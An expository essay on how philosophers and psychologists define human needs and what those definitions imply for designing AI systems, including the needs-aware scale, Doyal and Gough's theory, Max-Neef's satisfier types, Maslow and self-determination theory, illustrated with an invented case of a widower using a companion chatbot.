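# Defining human needs for AI design: universal requirements, gaps, and shared working definitions

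## What a need is and why AI design calls for a definition

A human need is something a person must have, or be able to do, for their life or functioning to reach some standard. Common examples are food, sleep and company. Philosophers have written about needs since Aristotle, and psychologists, economists, doctors and social workers have since adopted the idea. They have never agreed on a definition, largely because they have different standards in mind.

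This old disagreement has become a practical problem for people who build artificial intelligence, because so many of them say they aim to serve human needs. *Needs and Artificial Intelligence*, by Soheil Human and Ryan Watkins (2022), collects examples. The US National Research Council defined technology by its goal of changing the world to meet human needs. The investor and author Kai-Fu Lee predicted that AI will learn to serve them, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made serving them a main goal of "human-centred AI", an approach that starts from the people who will use a system.

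Disciplines define needs in different ways. Human and Watkins write that economists usually approach needs through the income elasticity of demand, a measure of how much spending on a good changes when income does. A household that loses income keeps buying bread but gives up restaurant meals, so bread looks like the necessity. Psychologists tend to look at what motivates people, while specialists in organisational performance measure the gap between current and desired results. Health care alone has at least five interpretations of need. A developer who wants to serve needs therefore has no agreed way to decide what the system should serve, rank one need against another, or check afterwards whether the system met any of them.

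Human and Watkins give the example of a sentence from a paper on conversational AI, which expresses hope for interfaces that let users convey their needs as easily as they would to another person. They list four assumptions behind it: people can tell their needs from their wants, they can put those needs into words a machine can use, the individual's needs come before everyone else's, and the machine can easily work out what would meet them. The sentence also leaves open whether the machine should treat a need differently from any other request. It most likely uses "needs" in the loose everyday sense of whatever the user is after. This matters because a system built on that sense will serve what users want, whether or not they need it.

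Later work supports this 2022 diagnosis. In *Needs Matter*, Huang and Desmet report that designers interpret the word "need" differently, which makes it harder for them to work together. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend or would approve of. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds this goal underspecified, since researchers rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly and often add desires and intentions as further candidates.

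### Two families of definition and a scale of systems

Human and Watkins write that many disciplines define needs by naming "universal satisfiers", such as self-actualisation (realising one's potential) or autonomy, while others use definitions based on deficiencies or gaps. Len Doyal and Ian Gough give a universal account, naming physical health and autonomy as the basic needs of every human being. Roger Kaufman, who worked on educational planning, defined needs as gaps in results, where a gap is the distance between a present state and a required or desired one.

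They also propose a scale for AI systems. It runs from needs-blind systems, whose makers disregard needs in design, operation or both, to needs-based systems, whose makers treat needs as the most central consideration. They call any system that is not needs-blind "needs-aware".

The scale measures how much weight needs carry, but not how a developer defines them. For example, two tutoring programs could both be fully needs-based. The first developer believes that every student needs autonomy, so the program lets students choose what to study. The second defines a need as the gap between a student's current score and the pass mark, so the program drills the weakest topic regardless of the student's wishes. Both programs sit at the same point on the scale, though a student would find them very different to use. The scale therefore cannot replace a definition. It is mainly useful for identifying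 systems whose developers gave no thought to needs.

In 2022 Human and Watkins judged most commercial AI to be blind to needs. They did not expect systems from Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Baidu to take needs as an input, and thought that when such systems did meet needs, it was often an unintended side benefit. Training still usually targets preferences, meaning people's rankings of one option over another. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes this approach in much of the AI safety literature, where developers infer preferences from behaviour or feedback and then optimise the system to satisfy them. An early and influential case is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings. The raters considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out that OpenAI then combined their feedback into a single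 reward signal, which treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste alike. The "harmless" criterion probably covers some needs, but a harmless answer can still leave a person without something they must have.

The tilt also has a commercial reason. In the companion editorial *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, Watkins and Human (2022) observe that finding out what people desire is much easier than identifying and ranking their needs, and that customers may well spend their money on what they desire rather than what is necessary. They warn that without precise definitions, we will get AI that merely helps people meet transitory wants.

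Some recent work aims further along the scale. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for AI systems to keep track of their users' needs, values and vulnerabilities as these change over time. In *Toward Needs-Conscious Design*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2025) worked with participants on a framework for AI that mediates communication between people. The participants identified a problem the researchers named "Empathy Fog," in which the recipient cannot tell how much attention and effort the sender put into a message. A sender's satisfaction rating would probably not reveal this problem, since the sender may be happy with the message.

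### The form of a need claim

Statements about needs are often short for "A needs X for Y", where A is the person, X is the thing, and Y is the end A needs it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of Mary, who needs a hat. A listener can sensibly ask what for, and learn that Mary wants to avoid sunburn. But when a parent mentions that the baby needs a clean nappy, it would be bizarre to ask what for.

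Philosophers distinguish instrumental needs from categorical ones. An instrumental need is for a means to some end a person has, and it carries no more weight than that end. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, for example, but that need gives no one a reason to supply it. A categorical need is for something, such as water, without which a person comes to harm whatever their aims. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) draws much the same distinction between "goal needs" and "welfare needs". Welfare needs include a toothbrush, a friend and the rent money, each of which helps to bring a life closer to a certain minimum quality. The two kinds often overlap. Someone may need to make breakfast now both because they intend to and because they will be worse off without it.

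Philosophers disagree about how deep the division goes. Brian Barry thought that every need claim has a hidden Y, and that once we know this end and what it is worth, the word "need" adds nothing. David Wiggins replied that in the categorical sense, the end of avoiding harm is already part of the word's meaning. To need water in this sense is to face harm without it, so the speaker doesn't have to supply a further end.

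Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, takes a position between them. His examples are "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination". The first sounds weightier, but "needs" does not seem to change meaning between the two sentences the way "bank" does between rivers and finance. Fletcher borrows an analysis of "must" from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. Slightly simplified, A needs X relative to a standard when A has X in every relevant possibility that satisfies the standard. The standard may be the rules of an election, the laws of nature or a person's good. The verb works the same way throughout, and the difference in weight comes from the standard.

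A developer does not have to settle this argument, because an instruction to "serve the user's needs" is incomplete on all three views. Barry and Fletcher both require someone to state the end or the standard. Wiggins fixes the end as avoiding harm, but someone still has to work out what counts as harm.

### Wants, satisfiers and time

A want is whatever a person desires, whether or not going without it would harm them. People want many things they do not need, and they can fail to want what they do need, as when a small child refuses food. Human and Watkins note that people may also want something that leaves them in greater need. This matters for AI because clicks, purchases and ratings are evidence of what people want or prefer, and are evidence of need only to the extent that people want what they need.

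Sceptics doubt that needs can be separated from wants, because refrigerators, central heating and the internet were once luxuries and many people now call them needs. Perhaps a need is only a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common way philosophers deal with this variation, which is to distinguish a need from its satisfiers, the particular objects, activities or relationships that meet it in a given setting. Everyone may need recreation, for example, but one person gets it from music and another only from walking in the mountains. Similarly, a refrigerator is one means of keeping food safe, which people have always had to do. This distinction answers much of the doubt, but it is less convincing for the internet, because it is harder to say which older need the internet meets.

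The distinction also guards against speaking as if only one thing could meet a need. Watkins and Human point out that saying "I need coffee" implies that nothing else will do, though often something else will. Fletcher argues that if rice would nourish a person as well as bread, they strictly need nourishment rather than bread, because they could reach the standard without bread. Colton thinks this is too strict for ordinary speech. Someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt can fairly say that they need a campfire, and also that they need warm clothes, although either would get them through the night. This seems right about how people talk, but the stricter vocabulary is safer for design, because a system that records the need as warmth can still offer clothes when there is no firewood.

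However, it is hard to infer needs from satisfiers, because one activity can meet several needs at once and one need may require several satisfiers. Human and Watkins add that an AI system might watch what someone does and infer a need that the person would describe quite differently.

Finally, philosophers distinguish dispositional needs, which people have even when they are met, from occurrent needs, which are currently unmet. Human beings have a dispositional need for sleep even when they are fully rested, while someone who has been awake for twenty-four hours also has an occurrent need for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only an occurrent need gives other people a reason to act, for instance by offering a bed. To respond to someone's needs at a given moment, an AI system would therefore require both a list of dispositional needs and information about which of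 them are unmet.

According to Colton, needing something does not imply lacking it. If it did, nobody could have what they need, and nobody uses the verb that way, although a person "in need" does lack something. Human and Watkins are inconsistent on this point. They first explain a need as an intrinsic necessity for the well-being or well-functioning of a person or other system, which a well-fed person has as much as a hungry one. But in their nutrition example, they identify the need with the difference between the level a person requires and the level that person has now, so someone who has eaten enough would no longer have the need.

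### Needs that go by the name of satisfiers

The phrase "universal satisfiers" can mislead a reader who goes on to other writers, because most needs theorists would call autonomy and self-actualisation needs and keep "satisfier" for the means of meeting them, which vary. Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn, in *Development and Human Needs*, class even food and shelter as satisfiers of a need for subsistence. In that vocabulary a universal satisfier is close to a contradiction, since satisfiers change from place to place. The phrase is also inconsistent with Human and Watkins's examples of satisfiers elsewhere in the same paper, which are carrots, bread, exercise and meeting friends. Perhaps they meant to complain that some disciplines list good things instead of saying what a need is. In the more common and clearer usage, autonomy is a need, if the universal accounts are right about it, and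 satisfiers are the many things that help people to live autonomously.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a man whose wife died recently spends three hours every night talking to a companion chatbot, a program designed to keep its users company in conversation. He asks for more. What should the system serve?

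## Needs as conditions every human life requires

Someone who holds a universal account would at first set the widower's request aside and ask what every human being must have, and then which of those things he lacks. Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, notes that a list of good things alone doesn't explain why its items belong there or why anyone should care whether people have them. A universal account therefore has to include a test for what goes on the list, usually whether people are harmed by going without the item.

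### Vital needs

David Wiggins became interested in need through a planning dispute. According to Reader, in *A Philosophy of Need*, proposals for new ring roads in London outraged Wiggins. Planners had weighed the destruction of homes and communities against the time drivers would save, and there were so many drivers that the total savings far exceeded the losses. Wiggins wanted a concept of need that this kind of calculation could not override.

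He describes needs along several dimensions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. "Badness" is how grave the harm would be if the need went unmet, and urgency is how soon someone must act to prevent it. The gravest harms are not always the most urgent to prevent. Asbestos in a ceiling threatens grave harm decades from now, while a person looking for a toilet faces a small harm within minutes. A need is entrenched if people can do little to change it, and substitutable if something else would serve instead. A rural worker with no bus service may lose their job without a car, which is a serious harm. But the need is not entrenched, because a new bus route would remove it, and it is substitutable, because a neighbour could give them lifts in the meantime. A type 1 diabetic's need for insulin can't be removed or met with something else in these ways.

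Wiggins calls a need vital when going without would be bad, the need is entrenched, and there is almost no substitute. He thinks these are the needs that matter morally. Urgency is not part of the definition, which seems right, because a diabetic with a fridge full of insulin still has a vital need for it.

Wiggins's view gives a designer a test for needs rather than a list of them, and the test may identify different needs for different people. Most people, for example, do not need insulin. Pölzler names Wiggins as an exception to the majority of researchers, who define basic needs as the same for almost everyone at almost all times. Wiggins's view is universal about the causes of needs, since he calls a need basic when it results from laws of nature, unalterable facts about the environment or facts about the human constitution.

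The test misses needs that only reduce the risk of harm. Wiggins's formal definition compares possible futures and counts something as a need only if a person cannot avoid harm without it. Colton objects that people need seat belts and vaccinations even though, with luck, they would be fine without them. He offers a version based on probability. Assessing a companion chatbot requires that version, because using one for three hours a night might isolate one widower and do another no harm.

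David Miller also defines needs as whatever a person must have to avoid harm, but he counts people as harmed when they cannot live a minimally decent life in their own society. He separates basic needs, the conditions of a decent life in any society, from societal needs, the larger set that a decent life requires in a given society. Food is a basic need, while literacy is a societal need wherever technology is advanced. This distinction helps classify internet access, which is hard to explain as a new way of meeting an older need. Where people have to go online to apply for work or see a doctor, Miller can call internet access a societal need. He argues that societal needs are just as objective as basic needs, even though they vary between societies. However, a developer who uses his definition has to know what a decent life requires in each place where people will use the system.

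### Four social roles

David Braybrooke bases his account of needs on what people typically do in a society. MacIntosh explains that Braybrooke's *Meeting Needs* (1987) separates "course-of-life" needs, which everyone has, from "adventitious" needs, which are instrumental, such as a cellist's need for a cello. Braybrooke counts something as a course-of-life need if a person could not carry out the roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker without it. Everyone should have what they would need to become a parent, so that whether to become one is a real choice.

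Braybrooke also compared several existing lists and kept much of what they had in common. He ended up with eight entries:

- a life-supporting relation to the environment
- whatever keeps the body intact, including food, water, exercise and rest
- companionship
- education
- social acceptance and recognition
- sexual activity
- recreation
- freedom from harassment, which includes not being continually frightened

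The widower is no longer a husband, but he is still a citizen and a householder, and perhaps a parent and a worker. Braybrooke asks whether he can still manage those roles, a practical question that his family could probably answer. But the method depends on which roles a society approves of, so if a society expected nothing of widowed old men, it would be easy to conclude that they needed very little.

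### From taking part to health and autonomy

Len Doyal and Ian Gough try to avoid this dependence on particular roles. Theirs is the most fully worked out universal account, because it starts from one premise about harm and ends with things a government can measure. Gough's *Lists and thresholds* later summarised the argument and compared the results with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities.

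The premise is that serious harm means being fundamentally unable to pursue one's own vision of the good. Anxiety and unhappiness alone do not count as serious harm. People pursue whatever they value by taking part in some way of life with others, and they learn from others what they are capable of. So everyone has an interest in taking part without serious and arbitrary limits, and Gough calls this "our most basic human interest".

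Doyal and Gough then borrow an argument from Kant that to act at all, a person needs a living, working body and enough mental competence to deliberate and choose. Physical health and autonomy are therefore the two basic needs. This argument is hard to reject from inside any culture, because even people who value obedience or prayer above individual choice must be able to act in order to obey or pray.

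"Autonomy" here means the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It does not mean independence from other people, or having one's own way. At a minimum, Doyal and Gough expect autonomous people to:

- have the intellectual capacity to form the aims and beliefs common to their way of life
- have enough confidence to want to act and take part
- sometimes do so, by forming consistent aims and talking to others about them
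- see their actions as their own
- understand what facts about the world limit their success
- be capable of taking responsibility for what they do

A person falls short when lacking one or more of these seriously disables them. Severe depression is a central example. Doyal and Gough cite evidence that it has a common core of symptoms in all cultures, however differently people explain it. These symptoms include hopelessness, indecisiveness, a sense of futility and lack of energy.

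Autonomy also depends on a person's circumstances. People need teachers to help them understand their own culture and what it expects of them, and they need opportunities to do things that matter socially. Doyal and Gough call all this "autonomy of agency". They add a higher level, critical autonomy, which is the capacity to compare cultural rules, reflect on those of one's own culture, work with others to change them and, in the extreme case, leave the culture. Critical autonomy also requires political freedom. Self-determination theory, in psychology, uses "autonomy" for something closer to a feeling of acting willingly, so "supports user autonomy" can mean different things in two design documents.

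There is also an argument that other people should meet these needs. A group that imposes duties on someone assumes that the person can carry them out, so it would be inconsistent to impose the duties and withhold the health and autonomy they require. This argument works well for adults but less well for babies, who have needs but no duties. The case for meeting babies' needs would have to rest on how bad it is for them to be harmed.

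### Intermediate needs and how much is enough

Health and autonomy are too general to guide a housing department or a software team, but a list of specific goods would be too narrow, because food and shelter vary from place to place. Doyal and Gough therefore look for properties that satisfiers share. For example, almost all foods supply calories, and all houses give some shelter from the weather. When such a property contributes to health or autonomy in every culture, they call it a "universal satisfier characteristic", or an intermediate need for short.

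Doyal and Gough list eleven needs. Six mainly support physical health: nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, a safe physical environment, safe birth control and child-bearing, and appropriate health care. The other five mainly support autonomy: a secure childhood, significant primary relationships, physical security, economic security and appropriate education. Researchers decide what belongs on the list by studying what causes health and autonomy and by comparing practices across cultures. Doyal and Gough also want the people whose needs are being defined to contribute what they know from experience, though Gough concedes that he and Doyal never worked out exactly how to reconcile this knowledge with the researchers' findings.

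The last step is measurement. Doyal and Gough (1991), in *Physical Health and Autonomy*, suggest indicators of both basic needs that researchers can use across cultures. Their benchmark is the best level that any society has achieved, which in the late 1980s they thought was Sweden's. For countries that could not yet match it, they suggested Costa Rica as the benchmark for those with middle incomes and Sri Lanka for poor ones.

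For intermediate needs they propose a "minopt", the smallest amount that produces the best level of health and autonomy. Extra food helps a hungry person a great deal at first, then less, and eventually not at all. Gough has since made this limit a defining feature of needs, describing them as satiable and wants as limitless. This may be the theory's most useful idea for software developers, because a team that aims to meet a need for company has to decide how much is enough, which a team that aims for more hours of use never has to do.

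Des Gasper criticises Doyal and Gough for starting from the avoidance of serious harm but ending up asking for critical autonomy and the best attainable health, which he thinks need a separate, stronger defence. He also faults them for leaving out parts of life, such as sex and religion, that some people manage without. He recommends a narrow list for setting minimum requirements and a broader one for describing a good life. Gough accepts much of this but still thinks the distinction between the two levels of autonomy is adequate. Gasper's advice seems sound for AI, since "do not leave users unable to cope" and "help users flourish" are different goals that require different evidence.

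### Nine needs and five kinds of satisfier

Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn wrote *Human Scale Development* (1991) for communities in Latin America that wanted to plan their own development. They name nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. They include idleness because they regard free time as inseparable from creativity. They rank no need above another, except subsistence, and treat each unmet need as a distinct kind of poverty, so a rich person can suffer from a poverty of affection.

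They arrange the nine needs in a grid with four headings: being, having, doing and interacting. For affection, for example, they list self-esteem (being), friendships (having), expressing emotions (doing) and privacy (interacting). They fill in the grid only as an illustration and expect each community to complete its own.

Their most original contribution is a classification of satisfiers by what each does to the whole set of needs:

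- A synergic satisfier meets one need and helps with others. Breastfeeding provides subsistence, and also protection, affection and identity.
- A singular satisfier meets one need and leaves the rest alone, as insurance does for protection.
- An inhibiting satisfier usually overdoes one need at the expense of others. An overprotective family gives protection but restricts freedom and participation.
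- A pseudo-satisfier gives a false sense of meeting a need, as status symbols do for identity.
- A violator destroys the chance of meeting the very need it is meant for, and damages others too. The arms race, which is supposed to provide protection, is one of their examples.

They classify commercial television as an inhibiting satisfier because they think it meets a need for leisure but crowds out understanding, creation and identity. They classify cultural television as synergic because they think it meets the same need and also adds to understanding. Their judgment of commercial television is debatable, but the principle is useful because it means that classifying a technology requires looking at what people do with it.

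The widower's chatbot could belong to any of the five types. If talking about his wife helps him understand his grief and then ring an old friend, it is synergic. If it gives him some company in the evening and changes nothing else, it is singular. If he enjoys every conversation but gives up his choir and half his sleep, it is inhibiting. If he feels accompanied while he types but finds that his need for affection remains, it is a pseudo-satisfier. The fifth type, the violator, is harder to apply because Max-Neef and colleagues say that violators are always imposed on people, and he chose the chatbot. It would come close to being a violator if a care service gave it to him and withdrew its human visitors to save money, and he then lost the habit of seeing anyone.

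His conversations with the chatbot might look much the same in all five cases. A developer would have to know what was happening to his sleep, his friendships and the rest of his week to tell them apart. A satisfaction score would be especially poor at detecting a pseudo-satisfier, because pseudo-satisfiers feel satisfying.

### Comparing the lists

| | Braybrooke | Doyal and Gough | Max-Neef and colleagues |
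|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the list | Necessary for four social roles | Necessary for taking part in any way of life | Recognisable to people, and broad enough to cover every satisfier |
| Length | Eight needs | Two basic and eleven intermediate needs | Nine needs |
| Food | Part of keeping the body intact | An intermediate need | A satisfier of subsistence |
| Company | Companionship; social acceptance | Significant primary relationships, mainly as a support for autonomy | Affection; participation |
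| Play | Recreation | No entry | Idleness |
| Sex | A need | No entry | A satisfier of affection |

Much of the disagreement is about how to classify things, such as food, but the disagreement about sex is more substantial. Doyal and Gough leave it out because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without it. But hermits presumably manage without close relationships, which Doyal and Gough do list. They might answer that hardly anyone becomes a capable adult without close relationships in childhood. That seems true, but it would not show that a seventy-year-old widower needs them now. Max-Neef and colleagues can say more directly that he needs company, because they don't have to show that he would be less capable without it. Braybrooke also lists companionship, but his test requires him to show that people could not carry out the four roles without it.

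### Whether the lists reflect one culture

Critics of universal lists of needs point out that people describe their own needs very differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of Bedouin who say they need camels, pita bread, copies of the Koran and swords, and young New Yorkers who say they need good internet access and reliable public transport. If both groups are right about themselves, a single list looks impossible. The philosophers who wrote such lists may have recorded only what educated people in their own societies happen to value.

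The standard reply is that needs are constant while satisfiers vary. Camels and trains, for example, both get people where they have to go. In the encyclopedia's example, Inuit have to take different health precautions from people who live among disease-carrying mosquitoes, but both groups need protection from the hazards around them. Doyal and Gough add that illnesses such as tuberculosis disable people in similar ways, whatever people in their culture believe about the cause. They also accuse relativists of inconsistency, since critics who reject universal standards usually rely on some of their own, for instance when they condemn cultural imperialism.

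The overlap between lists gives the reply some support. Doyal and Gough worked independently of Nussbaum, who started from Aristotle rather than Kant, and Gough finds that most of their entries match. But all three are academics in Britain or the United States, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a list from somewhere very different would be. Max-Neef and colleagues add some support because they wrote from Latin America and reached a broadly similar list. Yet they admit that they lack the evidence to say with certainty that needs are constant across history and cultures. They rely on common sense for most of their nine needs, and they suspect that identity and freedom appeared later in human evolution than the others.

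A survey gives the critics some support. In *Broad, subjective, relative*, Pölzler, Tomabechi and Hannikainen (2023) presented 149 English speakers in Britain and the United States with cases in which a supposed basic need lacked some feature, and asked whether it could still be a basic need. On a scale from −3 (the feature is not required) to +3 (it is required), the requirement that people in all cultures share the need averaged −1.54, so participants tended to reject it. This is a problem for Braybrooke, who said he was describing how English speakers use the word. But to reject the requirement, participants only had to accept that exceptions are possible, and a diabetic's need for insulin is enough to show that they are. Some may also have been thinking of satisfiers, which everyone agrees vary. The participants did accept that people can be mistaken about their basic needs, and that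 such needs are not just a kind of preference.

The reply from satisfiers has three limits, one of which is that it gives too little guidance. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book of the same title, identifies the key problem as avoiding relativism without making the theory too general to help with particular policies. Hardly anyone will object to "health", but a developer cannot tell from the word what to build. Adding detail makes the list more useful but also gives critics more to dispute. Soper credits Doyal and Gough with taking that risk by offering criteria that others can check.

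Another question is what counts as a need. Max-Neef and colleagues treat religion as a satisfier of identity, and they leave out a need for transcendence because they do not yet consider it universal. Suppose the widower prays for his wife every night. He probably wouldn't think of this as a way of maintaining his identity. He might say that he needs to pray and that the list leaves this need out. The distinction between needs and satisfiers cannot settle this dispute, because the dispute is about whether prayer is a need or a satisfier. Critical autonomy raises the reverse problem, since people who value loyalty above the freedom to leave may see it as one culture's ideal rather than a need.

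Paul Wetherly objected that Doyal and Gough's standard for meeting needs, which is taken from the best-performing countries of the day, is relative to history and therefore to culture. Gough answers that the theory is "relative in time but absolute in space", because at any one moment everyone can appeal to the same body of best knowledge. This is a fair defence of the list of needs, but it is less convincing for the amounts required, since Doyal and Gough themselves set different practical benchmarks for rich and poor countries in the same year.

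### A specification for the widower

Doyal and Gough give a designer the most to work with. Using their account, a designer might write down the following for the widower:

- The system must protect his physical health and his ability to form aims, make choices and act on them.
- He must have close relationships, medical care, adequate food and housing, and enough money to feel secure.
- The chatbot is one possible source of company. His family, his neighbours and a bereavement group are others, and the system must not make it harder for him to reach them.
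- More conversation counts as an improvement only while it makes him healthier or more able to take part in life.
- Warning signs include lost sleep, missed meals, less contact with people, and growing hopelessness or indecision.

Braybrooke would also count recreation as a need, so an enjoyable conversation could meet one of the bereaved man's needs even if it did nothing for his health. Max-Neef and colleagues would meet with him and other bereaved people and have them fill in the grid of needs themselves.

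The specification does not include the widower's request for three more hours. The designer would treat the request as evidence that he may be short of company, and would then find out whether the chatbot is a good way to provide it. Hopelessness and exhaustion are common soon after a death, so the designer would have to watch whether these warning signs ease over the following months instead of raising an alarm in the first week. The hardest thing to specify is how much company is enough. Doyal and Gough would look for the answer in research on bereavement and in what the widower says about his own days, but even a good answer would not by itself give the designer the authority to refuse him more.

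## Self-actualisation, autonomy and other psychological needs

Philosophers who defend universal accounts of need ask what people must have to avoid harm. Psychologists more often start with what motivates people and what makes them feel well. What people need to avoid harm can differ from what they are motivated to seek. For example, a lonely man may need friends long after he has stopped looking for them.

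### Maslow's hierarchy

Maslow (1943), in *A Theory of Human Motivation*, sorted human needs into five groups:

- physiological needs, such as food, water and sleep
- safety, including the order and routine that children depend on
- love, affection and belonging
- esteem, meaning both self-respect and the respect of others
- self-actualisation, or becoming everything one is capable of becoming

Someone who lacks both food and friends will want food more, so Maslow called the need for food "prepotent". Once people can count on eating, they start to care more about safety, then love, then esteem. Self-actualisation comes last and varies most from person to person. One person may realise their potential as a parent, another as an athlete or inventor.

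The theory is looser than the pyramid in many textbooks, which does not appear in the 1943 paper. Maslow thought most people had partly met all five needs at once. In his invented example, an average citizen might have met 85 per cent of their physiological needs, 50 per cent of their love needs and 10 per cent of their need for self-actualisation. He also listed seven kinds of exception to the order, including martyrs and people who create no matter what else they lack. He claimed only that basic needs are more widely shared than the conscious desires of any one culture, not that his list was universal.

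Maslow's list belongs with the universal accounts, despite his caution, but his explanation of how needs work is a gap account. He writes that "a want that is satisfied is no longer a want", and that a safe adult in a real sense has no safety needs, just as someone who has eaten is no longer hungry. The need remains only as a potential and would return if the person were in danger again. The needs on Maslow's list are therefore dispositional, while his theory of motivation is about occurrent needs.

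In *Toward a Psychology of Being* (1962), Maslow divided needs into deficiency needs and growth needs. He classed safety, love and respect as deficiency needs and proposed several tests for them. Going without one makes a person ill, and supplying it prevents or cures the illness. A deprived person who is free to choose will prefer meeting that need to other satisfactions, while in a healthy person the need is hardly active. Growth needs, chiefly self-actualisation, instead become stronger when they are met. For example, someone who learns to play the piano well usually wants to play more.

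A gap account suits deficiency needs because the gap closes at some level. One could also describe self-actualisation as a gap between what people are and what they could be, but this gap might never close, since each new ability makes others possible. Gough, who thinks all needs are satiable, would have trouble counting self-actualisation as a need. A developer who wrote "help users to self-actualise" in a specification would also struggle to decide when the system had done enough.

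### Whether needs come in a fixed order

The order of the needs is the weakest part of Maslow's theory. An Illinois State University introduction to the theory describes the empirical support as very limited, even though the theory has been influential for over seventy years.

In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Louis Tay and Ed Diener used answers that 60,865 people in 123 countries gave to the Gallup World Poll between 2005 and 2010. They tested how six needs related to people's ratings of their lives and their recent good and bad feelings. The needs, which roughly matched Maslow's, were food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy.

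In every region of the world, people who had met more of these needs were generally better off. Food and shelter mattered most for how people rated their lives, while social support and respect mattered most for good feelings. People tended to meet the basic needs first, as Maslow expected. But the benefit of meeting one need was largely independent of whether a person had met the others, so friends and respect were associated with good feelings even among people who lacked enough food.

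Maslow could reply that his order concerns what people want most, whereas Tay and Diener measured what people had and how they felt. That seems fair, but it makes the hierarchy much less useful for design, because a developer cannot conclude from it that lonely people's need for company can wait until their finances are secure. The poll is limited too, because it included only one or two questions on most needs, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before, and a single survey cannot establish whether respect makes people happier or whether happier people are more likely to notice it.

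### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, has no hierarchy. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, define a psychological need as a nutrient that is essential for a person's adjustment, integrity and growth. They name three:

- Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly, in ways one endorses. People whose autonomy is frustrated feel pressured or pushed in a direction they do not want.
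- Competence is the experience of being effective and using one's skills. Its frustration brings a sense of failure and helplessness.
- Relatedness is the experience of warmth and care, of connecting with other people and mattering to them. Its frustration brings exclusion and loneliness.

Researchers identified the needs for autonomy and competence through experiments on intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Positive feedback made people more interested in an activity because it made them feel competent. Rewarding people for something they already enjoyed could make them less interested, presumably because they felt that someone else was in control. Researchers added relatedness when they studied activities that are worthwhile but dull. People are more likely to come to value such an activity themselves when they feel close to whoever is encouraging it.

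Autonomy in this sense differs from both independence and the capacity for informed choice that Doyal and Gough describe. An old man who is glad to let his daughter handle his bills is acting autonomously. He would be more independent but less autonomous if he struggled through them alone because he was ashamed to ask for help.

Valery Chirkov and colleagues tested this distinction in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003). They asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various individualist and collectivist cultural practices. For both kinds of practice, people who followed one because they believed in it reported greater well-being than those who followed it under pressure. This answers one common charge of cultural bias, that psychologists have mistaken self-reliance, an American preference, for a human need.

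### How a candidate gets on the list

Vansteenkiste and colleagues leave the list open but set nine criteria for joining it. Five are fundamental:

- The need is psychological, which excludes hunger and sleep.
- It is essential. Meeting it contributes to growth and well-being, and frustrating it predicts problems and ill-being.
- It is inherent, an evolved part of human nature.
- It is distinct, with its own kind of experience, and does not arise merely because some other need has been frustrated.
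- It is universal, and matters whatever a person's culture or personality, and however much the person values it.

The other four describe how a basic need works. It affects many parts of life, appears in recognisable experiences, directs behaviour, and helps explain why some social settings benefit people and others harm them.

The distinctness requirement excludes some of the most familiar candidates. Vansteenkiste and colleagues regard the desire for security as a substitute that becomes important when controlling or uncaring people have frustrated someone's other needs. They say a craving for power may similarly be a response to feeling caged. Maslow, by contrast, gave safety its own level, and Doyal and Gough list both physical and economic security.

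Researchers are still considering other candidates. In a 2025 review, Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan discuss novelty, for which there is some early evidence, and benevolence, the sense of doing good for others. Doing good makes people feel better, but people who get no chance to do it may not suffer. Martela and Ryan therefore call benevolence an "enhancement need" rather than a "deficit need". The distinction resembles Maslow's, and the theory is also close to Wiggins's account, since going without a candidate must harm people for it to qualify.

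The treatment of benevolence suggests that such an open list can still exclude things, though critics may doubt it. A more serious problem is that the second criterion is weaker than the definition. Something can contribute to well-being without being essential to it, as holidays do for many people, so a study that shows a contribution isn't enough to establish a need.

### Unmet needs and frustrated needs

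Suppose a woman starts a new job and her colleagues are polite but never invite her to lunch. Her need for relatedness at work is unmet. If they stop talking whenever she walks in, they are frustrating it. A frustrated need is always unmet, but a need can be unmet without anyone frustrating it.

In self-determination theory, psychologists separate need satisfaction from need frustration because they expect satisfaction to lead mainly to well-being and frustration mainly to ill-being, such as exhaustion and anxiety. A questionnaire that asks only about satisfaction would give similarly low scores to someone who is bored at work and someone whose manager bullies them. Huyghebaert-Zouaghi et al. (2021) add a third state, "unfulfillment". In three samples of French- and English-speaking employees, unfulfillment was statistically distinct from both satisfaction and frustration, and the three states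 had different effects on outcomes such as job satisfaction and boredom.

Software can leave a need unmet or frustrate it. Nobody minds that a calculator does nothing for their need for relatedness, but a social app frustrates that need when it shows a teenager photographs of a party she was not invited to. This suggests that a developer could reasonably leave most needs unmet, provided that the product frustrates none of them.

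### Needs as motives and needs as requirements

Maslow describes needs as forces that drive behaviour until people meet them. Deci and Ryan describe them mainly as experiences people require to be well, whether or not they seek them. Kennon Sheldon argued in 2011 that both descriptions are correct and apply to different stages. In his two-process model, a person who lacks an experience such as closeness feels motivated to look for it, and the experience then rewards whatever behaviour produced it. The motivation resembles accounts of needs as gaps, while the rewarding experience fits accounts of needs as universal requirements.

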